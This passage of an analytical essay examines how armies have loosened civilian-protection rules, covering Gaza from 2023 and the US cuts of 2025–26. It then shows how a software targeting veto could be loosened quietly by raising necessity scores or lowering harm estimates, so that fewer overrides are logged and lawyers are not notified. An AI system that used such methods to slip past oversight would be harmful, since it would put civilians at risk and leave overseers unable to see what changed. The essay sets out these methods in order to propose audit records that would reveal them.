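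The change in October 2023 was much larger. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the day of Hamas's attack let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more.

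A senior officer told the newspaper that military leaders changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat. In its official statement, the army cited the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its fighters' efforts to hide among civilians. Exploitation of civilian protection was therefore one of the stated reasons, but the order applied to a fighter at home with his family whether or not he was using them as shields.

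By early December 2023, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 15,000 deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. The new limit cannot explain all of these deaths, because the army was also attacking many more targets and fighting on the ground. But a rule that allows 20 deaths to kill one junior fighter permits far more harm than one that usually allows none, especially when officers apply it to thousands of targets.

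Hamas showed little sign of moving away from civilians in response. In 2024 Israeli leaders were still saying that it used human shields and operated from schools and hospitals. If they were right, a year of much looser rules had not ended these practices. Hamas had few places to go where there were no civilians, however, so this is an imperfect test of deterrence.

Israel also found it hard to keep the looser limit in place. The New York Times reported that from November 2023, amid an international outcry, the army halved the number of civilians its officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. Artz's policy of always pursuing a shielded target would face the same pressure.

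### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

American policy had been moving towards more protection for civilians. Hunke, of the advocacy group CIVIC, describes a 2022 action plan, a 2023 instruction on reducing civilian harm, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that Congress wrote into law. Every combatant command (a headquarters for one region or function) also had staff who advised commanders on risks to civilians.

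In March 2025 the Pentagon told employees at its civilian-harm policy office and at the centre that both would close (Ismay and Khan, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). According to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel cited in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the administration also let lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of people and things that forces could target. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, lawmakers quoted a report that he had cut the staff at the commands "by more than 90 percent" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

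The stated aim of the cuts was "lethality". Daily Herald's *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* attributes them to a wish to let commanders concentrate on lethality, and Lawfare quotes Hegseth's slogan "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Neither account presents the cuts as a response to human shields or disguise.

According to War on the Rocks, critics inside the military say the extra protections make soldiers hesitate, get soldiers killed and would weaken American forces in a large war. The article argues that a large war fought in cities would put more civilians at risk, and that this is a reason to keep the protections.

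Before cutting the civilian-protection programme, Hegseth polled senior commanders on three options: reducing its staff by 65%, keeping only a small office near the Pentagon, or abolishing it. All of them opposed cuts and said the programme helped them do their jobs, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Their opposition makes military need a less convincing explanation for the cuts and suggests that politics mattered more.

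The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding the strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, put the number of noncombatants killed since the cuts in the hundreds. Neither figure shows how many would have died under the old policy, because the United States also fought more, including a war with Iran that began in February 2026. A rate per strike, like the Afghan rate per combat incident, would be more informative.

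In the worst known case, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iranian health officials said it killed more than 165 people, most of them children under 12. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that old intelligence data still labelled the school as military, although it was physically separate from the Revolutionary Guard complex next door and journalists could identify it from public sources. Enemy deception had little to do with the strike, and American forces apparently did not recheck the data in the rush of the campaign's first days.

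Nearly 2,000 targets were reportedly hit in the first four days, or about one every three minutes. At that pace, checks can fail even if the rules haven't changed. The ethical governor would have approved the strike if it had relied on the same outdated label. A separate check for a school in current imagery might have prevented the strike.

There appears to be no study of whether America's opponents used civilians less after the changes. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration of the programme. In September the United States stayed away from a meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters, held by a group it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

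### Whether any case meets the model's condition

In the model of shielding, loosening deters an opponent only if the attacker is nearly certain to strike and the opponent gains little from civilian deaths. With the earlier illustrative values, the chance of a strike had to exceed 80% even when the opponent gained nothing from the deaths. None of these cases clearly meets both conditions:

| Case | Main stated reason for the rule | Were strikes nearly certain? | Did the opponent gain little from civilian deaths? |
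|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, from July 2009 | Winning public support | No | Probably not |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Russian violations | No, some troops still held fire | Unclear |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | An existential threat, with hiding among civilians as one factor | Much closer, but limits remained | Probably not |
| United States, 2025–26 | Lethality | Unknown | Unknown |

Gaza came closest to meeting the first condition, since officers could attack a junior fighter even when they expected to kill 20 civilians. But the deaths brought Israel heavy international criticism, which Hamas could hope to benefit from, so the second condition probably wasn't met.

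Ukraine is different because a soldier who dresses as a civilian need not bring any civilians along. The second condition then matters less, and the disguise's chance of failing matters most. A tracksuit costs almost nothing, so the risk of being shot in one would have to be almost as high as the risk in uniform to deter soldiers from wearing one. Ukrainian forces could raise the risk that far only by shooting at nearly everyone who looked like a resident, or by becoming much better at telling disguised soldiers from residents.

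Governments sometimes want looser constraints so that they can win sooner, rather than to deter shielding, as in the American-led campaign in Mosul and Raqqa. In March 2017 its commander, General Stephen Townsend, said that the best way to end the suffering there was to win "and do it fast", according to Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019). He treated the Islamic State's cruelty to civilians as a reason to finish sooner. Such a policy could save lives even if it deterred no shielding, but its supporters would have to show that a shorter battle killed fewer people than a longer one would have.

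### Loosening through a software setting

An army could loosen a coded veto by changing one number, whereas changing a general's directive requires telling thousands of soldiers, some of whom will talk to reporters. In the ethical governor's design, altering a prohibition from the law of war requires two-key permission, but mission planners set the certainty thresholds themselves.

The necessity score would be an even simpler way to do it. Suppose planners propose 100 attacks on convoys. The table of acceptable collateral damage would treat them as follows:

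| Estimated collateral damage | Attacks proposed | Necessity level 2 | Necessity level 3 | Necessity level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or low | 60 | 60 allowed | 60 allowed | 60 allowed |
| Medium | 30 | Blocked | 30 allowed | 30 allowed |
| High | 10 | Blocked | Blocked | 10 allowed |
| Total allowed | 100 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

With the convoys scored at level 2, two people would have to override the veto for each of the 30 medium-damage attacks, and the system would log every override and notify military lawyers. If someone scores the convoys at level 3 instead, the software never blocks these attacks, so it logs no overrides and the lawyers aren't notified. The drop in logged overrides could look like an improvement.

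Lowering the estimate of civilian harm also loosens a veto. Suppose the limit is 10 civilian deaths and a building has 16 residents. If the software assumes that half have fled, it counts 8 and allows the strike, even though the official limit hasn't changed. Something similar reportedly happened in Gaza, where The New York Times found that the Israeli army often estimated the number of people in a building from mobile phone use in the wider neighbourhood. In earlier campaigns, it had commonly watched the building itself.

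In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described software called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. An intelligence source told the magazine that on days with too few targets above the certainty threshold, the unit attacked people with lower scores. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. If the account is accurate, the unit lowered the threshold because of pressure to find more targets, not because of anything the enemy did that day.

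Other changes would be even harder to notice. Engineers could require three detections of a red cross instead of one, or retrain the classifier on images in which emblems are rare. With MinAI, planners could add hospitals to the list of expected objects that the weapon ignores. Each of these changes can also have a good reason. A necessity score should rise when a target is more important, and a new classifier may be better overall.

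Secretly loosening a veto cannot deter shielding until opponents learn of the change. Take the earlier case of 20 shields and an opponent who gains nothing from their deaths. If the army secretly raises the chance of a strike to 90% while the opponent believes that the veto never fails, the opponent will keep bringing shields, and an average of 18 people will die each time, until the opponent works out what has changed. An army that wanted to deter shielding would have a reason to announce the change, so secrecy suggests some other purpose.

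### Records that would reveal it

An inspector would need a record of every change to a setting, with the old and new values, the date, the person responsible and the reason. The inspector would also need a record of every proposed attack, including those the software blocked, with the sensor data, the classifier version, the necessity score, the estimate of civilian harm and the result.

With these records, an inspector could run old attacks through the new settings and new attacks through the old ones. In the example above, the share of attacks blocked falls from 40% to 10% when the score rises from 2 to 3. Commanders may have started proposing safer attacks, so the fall alone doesn't show that the score caused it. But if the inspector reran the same 100 attacks at level 2 and the software blocked 30 that it had allowed at level 3, the higher score would be the cause. Someone would then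 have to explain why the convoys were rated more important.

Comparing estimated deaths with actual ones would reveal a biased estimate. If the software predicted 8 deaths in each of 50 strikes and investigators found an average of 15, a limit on estimated deaths would do little to restrict actual ones. The comparison requires investigations after strikes, which are difficult in enemy territory and won't happen unless someone is assigned to do them.

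Outsiders could look for a change in the rate of harm, as ISAF's casualty tracking made possible in Afghanistan, but they would need a lot of data. At the Afghan rates, 100 combat incidents would produce about 2 civilian casualties under the tighter practice and 4 under the looser one, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 1,000 incidents, the figures would be about 20 and 40, a difference much less likely to be chance, although a single strike with many civilian casualties could still distort them.

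Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, and if so which ones and when, even if they only advised a person. This would help, but the disclosure would also have to cover the settings in force at the time, because an algorithm's name does not reveal its threshold. Secrecy may prevent such disclosure. The Pentagon's inspector general withheld the report on its investigation of the 2021 Kabul drone strike because it was classified. Cleared inspectors and members of Congress could examine such records without publishing them.

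The United States has recently moved in the other direction. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database as it cut its civilian-protection staff, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. In a letter to Hegseth dated 13 May 2026, Crow and Warren cite an inspector general's report that evaluated what remained of the action plan. ProPublica reports that the inspector general described the department's civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". If the department also loosened a veto in software, it would no longer have the people most likely to notice and count the resulting rise in deaths.
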